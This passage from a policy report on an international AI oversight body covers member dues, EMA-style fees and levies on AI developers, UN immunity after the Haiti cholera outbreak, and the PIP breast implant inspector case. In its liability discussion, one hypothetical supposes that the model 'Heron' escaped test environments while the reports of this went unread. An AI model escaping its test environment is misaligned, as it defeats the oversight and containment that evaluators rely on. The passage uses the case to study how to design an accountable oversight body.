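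At the Shenzhen summit, Trump and Xi also agreed not to launch any major military operation without human involvement, Bessent said in remarks reported by The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a wider agreement on AI safety, but Bessent did not describe one in the remarks The Straits Times reported. China's state news agency quoted Xi only as saying that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

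Both governments still treat AI as a race. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A government that believes this will see any pause as a security risk as well as a commercial loss, unless it can verify that its rival has paused too.

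China sounds more open to a global body. After the September summit, its foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said the UN should have a central role in AI governance, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. But a UN body could have a central role without inspecting anyone, as the scientific panel already shows. At the November summit, Xi promised $20 million for Asia-Pacific cooperation and new institutions, for purposes ranging from digital technology to clean energy. That is a third of what China would owe the $300 million body each year on the UN scale, and none of it is for oversight.

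### Four remedies for reluctance

Trager and colleagues rely most on trade access as a remedy. ISIA would use it too. Its members could sell AI chips to each other but not to outsiders, which If Anyone Builds It's *Article VI* describes as an incentive to join. In the formula, trade access adds a benefit to membership. That benefit would have to be worth more than $4.3 billion a year to bring in the state whose rivals will join whether or not it does.

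There is some evidence that such pressure works. Trager and colleagues cite research finding that treaties with trade provisions were much more likely to have their intended effects. They also point to the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and publicly lists countries with weak controls. The share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022, although the effect on money laundering itself is hard to measure.

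But the United States helped found the task force, and an AI body might have to use trade pressure against the United States. Countries that barred American AI would lose many of the best models for their own hospitals and companies, and Washington could retaliate by cutting off their supply of chips. Customs officials would also struggle to trace which model a company had used to design a product. Trade access would therefore be more useful for bringing in smaller states once the two leading powers had joined.

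Sharing the benefits of AI could also attract small states. The country that saves $1 million by staying out would join if membership brought it computing time or training worth slightly more. Trager and colleagues want their organisation, or a separate one, to spread access to safe AI. However, the United States and China would have to supply much of what the body shared, which would raise the cost for the two states whose membership matters most. Sharing could also give more people dangerous abilities if the body misjudged which models were safe.

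Willing states could start without the others. Trager and colleagues note that a small club could agree faster and would share information more readily. The United States joins clubs when they suit it. On 15 November, it and nine partners, including Britain, India and Japan, signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting sensitive technology and supply chains, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. But that declaration is meant to secure the partners' AI industries, whereas a club that restrained its members' developers would leave rivals free to overtake them. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

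A club could reduce this problem by starting with incident reports and tests, and applying any duty to pause only once both the United States and China had joined. Each would then know that any pause it had to observe would also bind its rival, as in the first row of the table. However, either country could keep the duty from taking effect by staying out, as the states that have not ratified the test-ban treaty have done with that treaty.

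The last remedy is to separate dues from votes, as ISIA's draft does by giving each state one vote whatever it pays. Smaller states might trust the body more, and a large payer could not use its share of the budget to claim extra votes against an inspection at home. But on the computing scale, the United States would pay 70 per cent of the budget and hold one of the 15 council votes, and Congress could fairly question this. Trager and colleagues warn that powerful states may not join without extra influence, and list weighted voting, permanent seats and consensus decisions as ways to provide it.

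A compromise would give the largest payers more say over the total budget but no extra votes on individual inspections. They could still underfund inspections by voting for a small budget, so the founders would need to set a minimum inspection budget several years in advance.

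## The European Medicines Agency and fees from regulated companies

If states might refuse to fund an AI oversight body, its founders could charge AI developers instead. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses medicines for sale across the European Union, gets about nine-tenths of its income from fees paid by the companies it regulates. These fees protect it from most of the arrears that the nuclear agency faces, but critics say they also bring the EMA too close to the drug industry.

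### How the agency charges drug companies

The European Medicines Agency's budget for 2026 is €615.5 million, and 91.5 per cent of it comes from fees and charges, according to the agency's *Funding* page. *From FDA to MHRA* (Demasi, 2022), an investigation of six drug regulators for The BMJ, reported that the share was 20 per cent in 1995.

A company that wants to sell a medicine with a new active substance pays €865,200 when it applies. If the medicine is approved, the company usually pays another €232,400 a year, so by the fourth year its annual fees add up to more than the application fee. According to figures in the European Medicines Agency's *Budget 2026* (2025), annual fees on medicines already on the market make up 56 per cent of fee income, so the agency can count on more than half of its fees even in a year with few applications.

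*Regulation (EU) 2024/568 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) lists the agency's fees in its annexes and bases them on the cost of the work. The agency bills companies directly and can suspend its services until they pay. Fees should cover the agency's costs without building up a large surplus. The European Commission can revise them for inflation or changes in cost, unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. Small and medium-sized companies get 40 per cent off many fees, and the very smallest pay no fees once a medicine is approved.

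The agency passes €240.4 million, or 39 per cent of its budget, to national regulators, whose experts do much of the scientific assessment. Public money still provides about €46 million, mainly for public-health work. In 2024, the EU also paid €12.9 million to cover fees the agency had waived on medicines for rare diseases. Member states and EU institutions can request assessments for free.

### Whether fees bias decisions

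Demasi asked the six regulators how much of their budgets came from industry and how often they approved new medicines.

| Regulator | Budget from fees | Decisions that were approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 96% | 94% |
| European Medicines Agency | 89% | 88% |
| Britain | 86% | 98.5% |
| Japan | 85% | Not disclosed |
| United States | 65% | 69% for drugs, 29% for biological products |
| Canada | 50.5% | 83% |

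The regulators that rely more on fees generally approve more medicines, but six agencies are too few to show that fees are the reason. The Canadian figure also depends on what is counted. Lexchin (2023), in *New drug submissions in Canada*, found that Canada had approved 257 of the 272 submissions for new active substances from December 2015 to December 2022, or 94 per cent. That matches Australia's rate, although Canada relies on fees about half as much. Approval rates are also a poor measure of bias, because companies may apply only when they expect to succeed.

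The American studies that Demasi cites look more closely at how industry money might affect decisions. In 1992, Congress let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charge drug companies to speed up its reviews, and the agency accepted deadlines in return. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely than other drugs to be withdrawn for safety reasons or to need a serious warning later. Lexchin, who wrote the Canadian study, suggested to Demasi that reviewers feared missing a deadline would put fee income at risk. But a deadline could make reviewers rush even if taxpayers funded the agency entirely.

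Another study covered 15 years of votes by the FDA's outside advisers. Advisers whose only financial ties were to the company seeking approval were more likely to vote for its product. This is evidence about personal conflicts of interest, since the agency's fees do not go to the advisers.

A third study, by Mitchell, Trivedi and Bach (2022), reviewed three decades of the American fee law and concluded that reliance on fees had contributed to weaker standards of evidence. The law must be renewed every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates the terms with industry behind closed doors, according to *Characterizing public participation in Prescription Drug User Fee Act reauthorization, 2010–2021*. Companies can therefore influence how the agency works as well as what they pay. *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA* links these talks to the expansion of faster approval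 routes. The European agency has no equivalent negotiation, although companies can lobby the EU's lawmakers.

The European Medicines Agency has said that companies earn money from medicines and should bear most of the cost of regulating them. It was answering a request for information sent in January 2022 and published by FragDenStaat, a German transparency website. The agency added that EU law sets the fees, that companies pay before an assessment starts, and that staff and experts must declare their interests.

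Companies pay the application fee in advance, and the agency keeps it even if it rejects the medicine. But the agency earns annual fees only from approved medicines, which gives it an incentive to approve them. This incentive is small because one annual fee is about 0.04 per cent of the agency's budget, and approval also brings years of monitoring work.

The agency also charges companies up to €98,400 a request for scientific advice on developing medicines that it may later assess. Health Action International, a campaign group, said that fees for services create a "customer/provider relationship" and wanted the EU to fund the agency fully (Mezher, 2015, *Public Health Advocates Worry EMA and Industry are Too Cozy*). The agency told Applied Clinical Trials that critics misunderstood its advisory work. An AI body could avoid this dispute by publishing the same guidance for every developer.

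Seven specialists in drug development, all with declared industry ties, praised the fee-funded British regulator in a reply to The BMJ's *From FDA to MHRA* (2022), but agreed that adequate public funding was preferable to excessive reliance on fees. The evidence gives more reason to worry about letting companies negotiate the terms of their own regulation than about fees. It doesn't show that fees have biased the European agency's decisions.

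### What AI developers could pay

Curl put audit fees at $10 million a year, based on about 45 developers paying about $200,000 each. Those figures multiply to $9 million, which is 18 per cent of the low end of his $50 million to $500 million range for a standards body and less than 2 per cent of the high end.

The fee could be much higher. Curl notes that public companies in the United States spend an average of $2.2 million complying with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a law on financial reporting. If 45 developers each paid that much, they would raise $99 million, more than half of the $185 million worked budget. To cover all of it, each would have to pay about $4.1 million. The largest developers could easily afford this, but it might ruin a small one.

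A levy on revenue would scale each company's fee with its size. At 0.1 per cent, every $10 billion of revenue raises $10 million. Reported revenue for private developers is often unaudited, and it may be annualised, meaning a recent month's sales multiplied by 12. If a company's monthly sales rise steadily and double over a year, the annualised figure at the end is about a third higher than the year's actual revenue. A levy should therefore use audited revenue for a completed year.

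To compare the charges, suppose, using invented figures, that ten large developers have a total of $200 billion in audited AI revenue. Developer A earns $80 billion, B earns $60 billion, C earns $30 billion and the other seven share the remaining $30 billion. Together, the ten use 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year for training and pay a computing levy of $100,000 per 10²⁴ FLOP. If renting an H100 chip costs $2 an hour and training uses 40 per cent of its maximum speed, the levy adds about 7 per cent to the cost of computing.

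The last column shows the bill for a small developer with $10 million in revenue and one training run of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Charge | Total raised | Stability | Easiest way to avoid it | Small developer's bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 audit fee for 45 developers | $9 million | High, unless developers merge or close | Operate where audits are voluntary | $200,000 |
| 0.1% of revenue | $200 million | Moderate, because it follows sales | Sell AI as part of another product | $10,000 |
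| $100,000 per 10²⁴ FLOP | $200 million | Low, because a few large runs dominate | Train in a non-member state | $200,000 |

The revenue levy is the easiest on small developers, but it would miss state programmes that sell nothing. It would also be hard to apply to a company that adds AI to its search engine or office software without charging separately. The computing levy would cover both if inspectors could measure training. But developers could relabel some training as ordinary use of a model, and more efficient methods would reduce the levy's income even if models became more dangerous.

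Exempting each developer's first 10²⁵ FLOP would reduce the small developer's computing fee to zero, and the body would lose only $10 million from the ten large developers. A discount on the flat audit fee would help less. With the European agency's 40 per cent discount, the small developer would still owe $120,000, or 1.2 per cent of its revenue.

### Depending on two or three companies

Under the revenue levy, A would provide 40 per cent of the body's income, and A and B together 70 per cent. Unlike a donor, A could not legally stop paying whenever it disliked a finding. But the body would still have a financial interest in A's success. If the body refused to certify A's next model and A's revenue fell by a quarter, the body would lose $20 million a year, more than the worked budget allows for all its inspections. The European agency loses far less when it rejects a medicine, because it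 collects fees on more than a thousand others.

The danger is greater if the body can halt development. A six-month pause in all training would cost it about $100 million under the computing levy. Income from the revenue levy would fall much less at first, because companies could keep selling existing models. Evaluation fees would stop coming in as developers ran out of new models to submit. A computing levy would be especially unsuitable for ISIA, since its treaty would ban the large training runs that bring in most of the money.

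The body could reduce its financial incentive to approve models by charging the same evaluation fee whether a model passes or fails. It could also charge developers an annual supervision fee, whether or not they have a certified model. A refusal would then not immediately reduce its income, although a long pause might still do so by driving some developers out of business.

Fixing fees in the treaty would stop the largest companies from bargaining over them, as drug companies do with the FDA. But a fixed sum would lose about a quarter of its value in ten years at 3 per cent inflation, and amending a treaty can take years. The founders could put the fee formula in the treaty and the amounts in an annex that member states can update, much as the EU does for its medicines agency. Developers should have to provide cost and revenue data but have no vote on the rate.

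States could collect the levy for the body, so that its staff did not have to ask developers for money, but this would bring back the risk of arrears. If A and B were both American, the United States would collect $140 million and could withhold it, whereas its dues in the worked budget are only about $41 million. Direct payment by developers is safer, and the body could refuse to evaluate a model until its developer paid, although this would work only if the developer needed the certificate.

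A reserve would help the body survive a pause that it had ordered. A reserve covering six months of the worked budget would be $92.5 million. If the levy raised $200 million a year and the body spent $185 million, it would take just over six years to save that much. The founders would need to fill the reserve earlier or set a higher levy at first. If the body had a rule against large surpluses, as the European agency does, they would also need an exception for the reserve.

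### Why national laws are still needed

A treaty alone cannot give an international body the power to tax companies, because treaties normally bind states and most constitutions leave taxes to national legislatures. The body would also need national courts to recover money from a company that refused to pay. Member states would therefore have to pass laws that either create a levy or require developers to buy the body's audits. Curl's estimate depends on the second kind of law.

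The European Medicines Agency avoids this problem because EU members have given EU institutions the power to make laws that apply directly to companies, so the regulation on the agency's fees needs no separate national law. The United States and China are unlikely to give an AI body similar power, so either country could end its developers' payments by repealing its own law.

Some laws already make technology companies pay for outside scrutiny. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to pay for an annual independent audit. The Act covers risks from their services, which can include AI features, but doesn't require a general safety test of every frontier model. The EU's AI Act will require some providers of high-risk systems, such as certain biometric tools, to pay for an outside assessment before selling them. Developers of the most capable general-purpose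 models must also evaluate them, but can do much of that work themselves. The White House accord, which is voluntary, includes an outside auditor.

The European Commission also charges platforms for supervising them under the Digital Services Act, up to 0.05 per cent of their worldwide annual net income. This cap would work poorly for AI because a developer that made no profit would pay nothing. Meta and TikTok challenged their fees, and in September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the fee decisions because the Commission had set the calculation method in the wrong type of legal act. The court left the fees in place while the Commission corrected the error. An AI body's founders should expect similar lawsuits, and would need to write the formula into each member's law before sending the first bill.

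## The UN and cholera in Haiti

Dues and fees would pay for an oversight body's work, but someone would also have to compensate people harmed by its mistakes. The United Nations faced this problem after its peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010 and more than 9,000 people died. A treaty gave the UN immunity from lawsuits and required it to offer some other way to settle private claims. The UN refused to hear the victims' claims but kept its immunity.

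### How the outbreak began

Haiti has no record of cholera before October 2010. On 8 October, peacekeepers from Nepal began arriving at a UN camp in Mirebalais after training in Kathmandu during a cholera outbreak there. Within days, villagers who drew their water from a stream near the camp's toilets fell ill. On 16 or 17 October, a contractor emptied the camp's waste tanks, found the septic pit full and dumped the waste, which ran into the stream and then into the Artibonite River. By the next morning, many people downstream had cholera.

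This chronology comes from Philip Alston's *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights* (2016). Alston was an independent expert reporting to the UN and was highly critical of its conduct.

Some scientists had suggested that cholera bacteria already lived in Haitian waters and that the January 2010 earthquake or heavy rain had activated them. A panel appointed by the Secretary-General rejected this theory in May 2011. It traced the outbreak to a South Asian strain that human waste had carried into the stream. But it pointed to Haiti's poor sanitation and health care as well. It blamed a "confluence of circumstances" and concluded that nobody was at fault. In 2013, the panel's members wrote that people at the camp were the most likely source.

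The panel's finding of no fault was weak. Its members explained that nobody had brought cholera to Haiti deliberately, but the legal question was whether the UN had been negligent. Poor sanitation helps explain why the disease spread so fast, but it doesn't explain how cholera reached the country.

By 28 May 2016, the UN had recorded 9,145 deaths and 779,212 infections, about 7 per cent of the population. Later studies suggested that the true death toll was substantially higher.

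### The claim the UN would not hear

In November 2011, about 5,000 victims filed a claim with the peacekeeping mission. They said the UN had failed to screen its troops for cholera, manage the camp's waste, test the water or act quickly once the disease appeared. They asked for a fair hearing, compensation, preventive measures and a public apology.

Two sections of the UN's 1946 immunity convention applied. Section 2 protects the UN from "every form of legal process" unless it expressly waives its immunity. Section 29 requires the UN to "make provisions for appropriate modes of settlement" of disputes "of a private law character", meaning those that could arise between private parties, such as a claim after a traffic accident. In 1998, the UN told the International Court of Justice that its immunity did not leave claimants without a remedy. The UN's agreement with Haiti also provided for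 a claims commission, but the UN never set one up.

In February 2013, the UN's chief lawyer replied that the claims were "not receivable", because considering them would involve "a review of political and policy matters". In July, she refused to accept a mediator or meet the victims' lawyers.

That reading of Section 29 is hard to defend. A company that let sewage run into a river would face the same kind of claim, and almost any claim of negligence involves some review of the defendant's policies. The UN often settles claims from people injured by its peacekeepers. A former official who handled such claims for ten years could name only one other case the UN had rejected on this ground, which concerned lead poisoning in camps in Kosovo. The UN did not publish the legal opinion behind its refusal, so outsiders could not check the reasoning.

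### Why the lawsuit failed

In October 2013, victims sued the UN in New York. The UN did not appear in court, but the US government argued for the UN's immunity. A judge dismissed the case in January 2015, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld the dismissal in August 2016 in *Georges v. United Nations*.

The victims argued that the convention gave the UN immunity on condition that it offered another remedy. The judges replied that Section 2 names only one exception, an express waiver, and that nothing in the text makes immunity depend on Section 29.

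The victims also argued that the UN had broken the convention and so lost the convention's benefits. The court did not decide this question, because private people usually cannot rely on a breach of a treaty unless a state protests, and no state had. The court also rejected the claim that immunity violated American victims' constitutional right to go to court, because that argument would have undermined the immunity of judges and legislators too.

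The people Section 29 was meant to benefit therefore could not enforce the duty it created. A government could have tried. Under Section 30 of the same convention, a dispute between the UN and a member state about the convention goes to the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion, which both sides must accept. No government did this. Haiti had the strongest reason to, but it relied on the UN for peacekeepers and aid.

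A second group of victims argued that the UN had waived its immunity by repeatedly saying it would accept liability for damage caused by peacekeepers. They also lost. In 2018, the appeal court held in *LaVenture v. United Nations* that the UN and its mission had "absolute immunity" in domestic courts.

Judges in other countries might decide differently. In 1998, a Paris appeal court held that UNESCO's agreement with France required the organization to provide another forum for disputes. The New York judges considered that decision irrelevant because it concerned a different agreement. An AI oversight body with a vaguely worded treaty could therefore be immune from lawsuits in one member state but not in another.

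### An apology and $21.9 million

The UN changed course in August 2016, after a draft of Alston's report leaked. On 1 December, Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon apologised to the Haitian people, saying "we simply did not do enough", according to UN News' *UN’s Ban apologizes to people of Haiti* (2016). He accepted a "moral responsibility" to the victims, but the UN still denied legal responsibility.

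Ban asked for about $400 million over two years. Some of it would go to fighting cholera and improving water supplies, and the rest to the people most affected. The contributions were voluntary, reportedly because the United States and other powerful members opposed compulsory ones.

By the end of 2025, the fund set up for this purpose had received $21.9 million, or 5.5 per cent of its target, and had 56 cents left to allocate, according to the UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *Financial Reporting on Sources and Uses of Funds* (2026). The American aid agency USAID gave $10 million of the total. The 45 donors include Belize, Grenada and Palau, which gave $79 each, but not China, Russia or Germany. Some governments may have helped Haiti in other ways.

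The fund also spent its money slowly. Caribbean News Service's *Rights group blasts UN for Haiti cholera inaction* reports that UN human rights experts complained that it had spent only $3.2 million after about three years. By the end of 2024, it had spent $17.8 million. The UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists emergency health work and projects in 43 communities, including water points, latrines, a youth centre and a solar-powered mill. It describes no payments to individual victims.

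The donations amount to about $28 for each infection recorded by May 2016. The victims' lawsuit had sought $100,000 for each death and $50,000 for each illness. The total, almost $40 billion, was nearly five times the UN's annual peacekeeping budget and more than any Secretary-General could have promised.

But since 1998, the UN has limited compensation for injury, illness or death caused by peacekeeping to $50,000 per person, with the amount based on local standards. Paying the maximum for every recorded death would have cost $457 million, not much more than Ban requested. The UN could have owed more if a tribunal had found gross negligence, to which the limit does not apply. Still, it could probably have afforded to compensate the families of the dead if its members had treated the payments as a debt they had to share.

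### When an organisation is responsible

The UN's immunity left open whether it had broken international law. The International Law Commission's 2011 articles on the responsibility of international organizations offer a way to answer that question, and to analyse the Heron case, in which the oversight body certified a model after leaving out a required test. The commission's expert on the subject admitted that there was "insufficient availability of practice" to draw on.

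Article 4 covers omissions as well as actions, so leaving out a test can be a wrongful act. An organisation can be responsible for contractors who carry out one of its functions, as well as for its staff, so it cannot avoid responsibility just by outsourcing a test.

Responsibility is harder to assign when staff are borrowed. Under Article 7, the conduct of people whom a state lends to an organisation is attributable to the organisation if it has effective control over that conduct. If Britain's AI Security Institute had lent the Heron evaluators to the body, and officials in London had told them to leave out the test, Britain might be responsible instead. An oversight body that relied on national institutes would need to put in writing who gave the evaluators their orders.

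Under Article 10, an organisation can also be responsible for breaking obligations that it owes its members under its own rules. If the member states had adopted the testing manual as a binding rule, country B could argue that the body broke a duty to it by leaving out the test. The argument would be much weaker if the staff had written the manual as internal guidance. If country D had never joined the body, it probably could not rely on the manual, even though Heron shut down hospitals there too.

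A failure to act can make the body responsible only if it had a duty to act. It had a duty to run the missing test if the manual was binding. It probably had no duty to order a pause if the treaty said only that it "may" order one. The UN rejected claims that its peacekeepers had failed to protect people from the Rwandan genocide in 1994 and the Srebrenica massacre in 1995. Alston thought those claims were different from the Haitian ones, because they concerned judgements about how to carry out a mission, while the Haitian claims concerned a failure to take basic precautions.

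Some AI cases would fall between these examples. Suppose the body received three reports that Heron had escaped from test environments, and nobody read them. If the treaty required staff to review each report within, say, seven days, that would be a clear breach. Without a deadline, the body could argue that it had used its judgement about which reports mattered most. Founders who want the body to be accountable should give it specific duties, although these would also make the body easier to sue.

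### Proving that the missing test mattered

The body would probably defend itself much as the UN did over Haiti, by pointing to other causes. The developer built Heron, another company wrote the vulnerable software, and some hospitals may have failed to update it. In international law, other causes do not usually reduce what a wrongdoer owes, unless the victim contributed to the damage. But country B would still have to show that the body's breach caused the losses.

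That requires evidence that the missing test would have revealed the flaw, and that a failed test would have kept Heron off the market. The second point would be fairly easy to prove if the law required a certificate, but if certification was voluntary, the developer might have released Heron anyway.

Courts have treated this kind of uncertainty differently. In 2007, the International Court of Justice found that Serbia had failed in its duty to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica. It awarded Bosnia no compensation, because it could not be sufficiently certain that Serbia's efforts would have stopped the killing. In 2019, the Dutch Supreme Court ruled on the case of about 350 men whom Dutch peacekeepers had sent away from their compound at Srebrenica. It estimated that the men would have had a 10 per cent chance of survival if they had stayed, and made the Netherlands liable for 10 per cent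 of their families' losses.

If the missing test had a 40 per cent chance of catching Heron's flaw, the body would owe victims nothing under the international court's approach and $12 billion under the Dutch approach, which is 40 per cent of the $30 billion in damage. The founders could write either rule into the treaty, or a presumption that the breach caused the damage whenever the body skipped a mandatory test. They should also require the body to keep detailed test records, because without them victims could not estimate the chance that a missing test would have caught the flaw.

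### Making the members pay

A body with a $185 million budget could not pay $12 billion, or even $1 billion, without money from its members. Under Article 40, the organisation must take appropriate measures, in line with its rules, to get that money, and the members must take the measures that those rules require.

If the oversight body's rules don't cover compensation, its members may owe nothing beyond their normal dues. The UN General Assembly could have added compensation for Haiti to members' dues, so the obstacle to paying it was political.

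Ordinary creditors of an international body may be unable to recover its debts from its members, as happened with the International Tin Council. More than 20 governments, including Britain's, belonged to the council, which bought and sold tin to keep its price stable. In 1985, the council ran out of money, owing banks and metal traders hundreds of millions of pounds. The creditors sued its members in London. In 1989, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that the council was legally separate from its members and that they did not have to pay its debts.

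The creditors recovered £182.5 million when the governments settled in 1990. But the debts came from commercial contracts, and the creditors were banks and brokers that could fund a long lawsuit. A hospital in country B would probably have less influence over the body's members.

The 2011 articles make a member responsible in only a few situations, such as when it knowingly helps the organisation break the law or forces it to do so. Article 61 covers a state that avoids one of its own obligations by causing the organisation to do what the state could not lawfully do itself. For example, country A might have a treaty duty to test dangerous models before export, and avoid it by getting the body to certify Heron without the test. An ordinary vote for a small budget would not be enough to make A responsible.

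Article 62 applies if a member accepts responsibility towards the victim for the wrongful act, or leads the victim to rely on its responsibility. It would apply to Country A if A had promised importers that it would cover any damage from models the body certified. Even then, the articles presume that A's responsibility is secondary to the body's. The founders could instead write a treaty that makes all members jointly liable, as states have done for some space accidents.

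### Where the victims of Heron could sue

Some international organisations lack the UN's absolute immunity in American courts. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation*, farmers and fishers in India sued the World Bank's private lending arm, which had lent $450 million for a coal-fired power plant. They said the plant had polluted their land and water, and that the lender had failed to enforce the environmental conditions of its loan.

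In 2019, the US Supreme Court ruled that a 1945 American law gives international organisations the same immunity that foreign governments have today, which since 1976 has included an exception for commercial activity. The villagers who brought the case still lost in 2021, because a lower court found that their claim mainly concerned conduct in India, not commercial activity in the United States. An organisation can also have broader protection under its own treaty, as the UN does.

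This case is closer to Heron than the cholera case is, because another company caused the pollution and the defendant had failed to supervise it. The oversight body would be more likely to face a similar lawsuit if it sold voluntary certificates, because private auditors also sell them. Granting compulsory licences looks more like government regulation, which the commercial exception does not cover. Fees could therefore make the body less dependent on states but expose it to lawsuits in the country where many frontier developers are based.

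The 1945 law generally covers only organisations in which the United States participates. If the United States did not join the oversight body, the body might have no immunity in American courts.

The table shows where the Heron victims could bring their claims.

| Claim | Where | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital against the body | Courts in country B | The body's immunity |
| Hospital against the body | US courts | Any treaty immunity, and the need to show commercial activity in the United States |
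| Hospital against the developer | Courts in country A or B | Proof of fault in some countries, and the developer's limited assets |
| Country B against the body | Arbitration, or a binding advisory opinion | Available only if the founders provided for it |
| Country B against country A | International Court of Justice | Both states must accept the court's jurisdiction, and A must have broken a duty of its own |

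Victims could struggle to establish where to bring even the claim against the developer. Chesterman (2021), in *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, warned that it may be impossible to link some AI systems to a particular jurisdiction. Copies of Heron might run on rented machines in several countries, controlled by customers in others. Without an agreed forum, victims might spend years arguing about which court should hear the case.

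### Immunity and a claims tribunal

An oversight body has good reasons to want legal immunity. Without it, a developer whose model failed a test could sue in its home country and ask a friendly judge to block the result. A hostile government could use its courts to seize the body's money or obtain confidential test records. Evaluators who feared huge damages might refuse certificates to safe models.

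An independent tribunal could hear victims' claims while an AI oversight body remained immune in national courts. Alston thought the UN could have accepted responsibility in Haiti without giving up its immunity, and that its refusal made judges more likely to reconsider that immunity. Letters Blogatory's *Case of the Day* (2016), a lawyer's commentary on the appeal, rejected his view that the UN's position was legally indefensible, but argued that the UN, having preserved its immunity, should offer victims some process.

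The Haiti case also suggests that immunity can weaken an organisation's incentive to correct its mistakes. According to Alston, UN auditors still found serious deficiencies in the mission's waste management almost four years after the spill. A tribunal might not have fixed this, but it could have made the UN pay for the delay.

The main objection to a tribunal is that it would attract too many claims. Alston replied that consistent rules and affordable settlements need not produce a rush of new cases. He noted that the UN had made lump-sum payments for damage by peacekeepers before, including to Belgium in 1965. Those settlements were far smaller than one covering nearly 800,000 people would be.

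A better precedent for handling that many claims is the UN Compensation Commission, which dealt with losses from Iraq's 1990 invasion of Kuwait. It paid about $52 billion to roughly 1.5 million claimants, and used fixed sums for common losses to avoid holding a full hearing for each person. But the money came from Iraq's oil revenue, and an AI body would have no comparable source.

The tribunal would therefore need narrow rules. It could hear claims for death, injury and property damage when the body had failed in a specific duty, such as carrying out a required test. Developers could ask it to overturn a pause but not to award damages for one. A month's delay across the industry could cost billions of dollars, so compensating even a few developers could use up the money meant for accident victims.

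If the treaty capped the body's liability at $1 billion per accident and members paid that over five years, they would owe an extra $200 million a year, more than the whole $185 million worked budget. The $1 billion would cover only a thirtieth of the Heron damage, so victims would still need to claim against the developer. But if the tribunal paid for deaths and injuries first, it could give 5,000 families $200,000 each.

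The treaty should make these payments compulsory before any accident happens, because members may give little afterwards, as happened with the Haitian fund. Some members would probably still pay late, so the tribunal would need a reserve for the most urgent claims.

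## The inspector in the breast implant scandal

Immunity might protect the oversight body from lawsuits, but it would not normally cover a private inspector. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with unapproved industrial silicone while TÜV Rheinland, a German inspection company, certified its quality system. Several French courts have since ordered TÜV to compensate victims, even though PIP had deceived it. German courts have been much more reluctant to do so. An inspector that approved a dangerous AI model would probably face the same arguments about liability.

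### Thirteen audits and no breach found

Under EU law, PIP could not sell its implants without a certificate from a notified body, a private inspector that a government has approved. The manufacturer chooses the inspector and pays it. TÜV, PIP's inspector, had to check that PIP's procedures met the legal requirements and that PIP followed them, but it had no general duty to test the implants.

TÜV inspected PIP's premises 13 times between October 1997 and January 2010 and never found a breach, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin. PIP knew when the auditors were coming, and its staff hid the industrial gel before they arrived.

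But PIP's accounts contained a clue, and the auditors could read them. PIP was buying too little approved gel for the number of implants it made, and in 2004 it bought none, according to *Arrêt n° 301 FS-B* (2023), a decision of France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation. Anyone who compared the two quantities would have realised that PIP was using some other gel.

The French medicines agency uncovered the fraud during an inspection in 2010. PIP collapsed, and a court later sentenced its founder to four years in prison. The company had sold around one million implants worldwide, and Implant Register's *Testing company to pay more than ten million euros* (2024) puts the number of women affected at 400,000. About 30,000 of them were French, and more than 18,000 of those had their implants removed. The Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) noted that some removals were precautionary, because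 the health ministry recommended removal for everyone.

The victims sued TÜV partly because nobody else could pay. PIP's insurer had capped its cover at €3 million, or about €460 per victim, according to *Responsabilité de l'Etat et dispositifs médicaux*. Surgeons were liable only for their own faults, such as failing to warn a patient of the risks.

### The EU court's ruling and the national courts

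Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and later had them removed, claimed €40,000 from TÜV. She argued that the auditors would have discovered the fraud if they had inspected PIP's delivery notes and invoices. The German courts asked the EU's highest court what the law required of TÜV.

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) that a notified body has no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read the manufacturer's business records. However, if it has evidence that a device may not comply with the rules, it must take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court also held that the notified body's role is to protect patients. Palmer and Campbell (2017) explained in *Product Liability Alerter on Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* that the court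 left national courts to decide whether patients could claim compensation.

Before this ruling, every German court that had considered the PIP cases had decided for TÜV, according to National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim in June 2017 because the lower courts had found no warning signs that should have made TÜV inspect more closely. In a health insurer's case in 2020, the court accepted that a notified body can in principle owe patients compensation, and sent the case back to a lower court.

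French judges also disagreed. In 2013, a commercial court in Toulon found TÜV and the French subsidiary that carried out inspections liable. An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared both companies in 2015, by which time TÜV had paid victims €5.8 million, Le Quotidien du Médecin reported. The Cour de cassation overturned that decision in 2018. In early 2021, judges in Versailles sided with TÜV, but a month later the Aix court ruled against it in a related case because of the "obvious discrepancy" between the gel PIP bought and the implants it made, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021). In May, the Paris appeal court held TÜV liable only for the period after 1 September 2006, Le Quotidien du Médecin reported.

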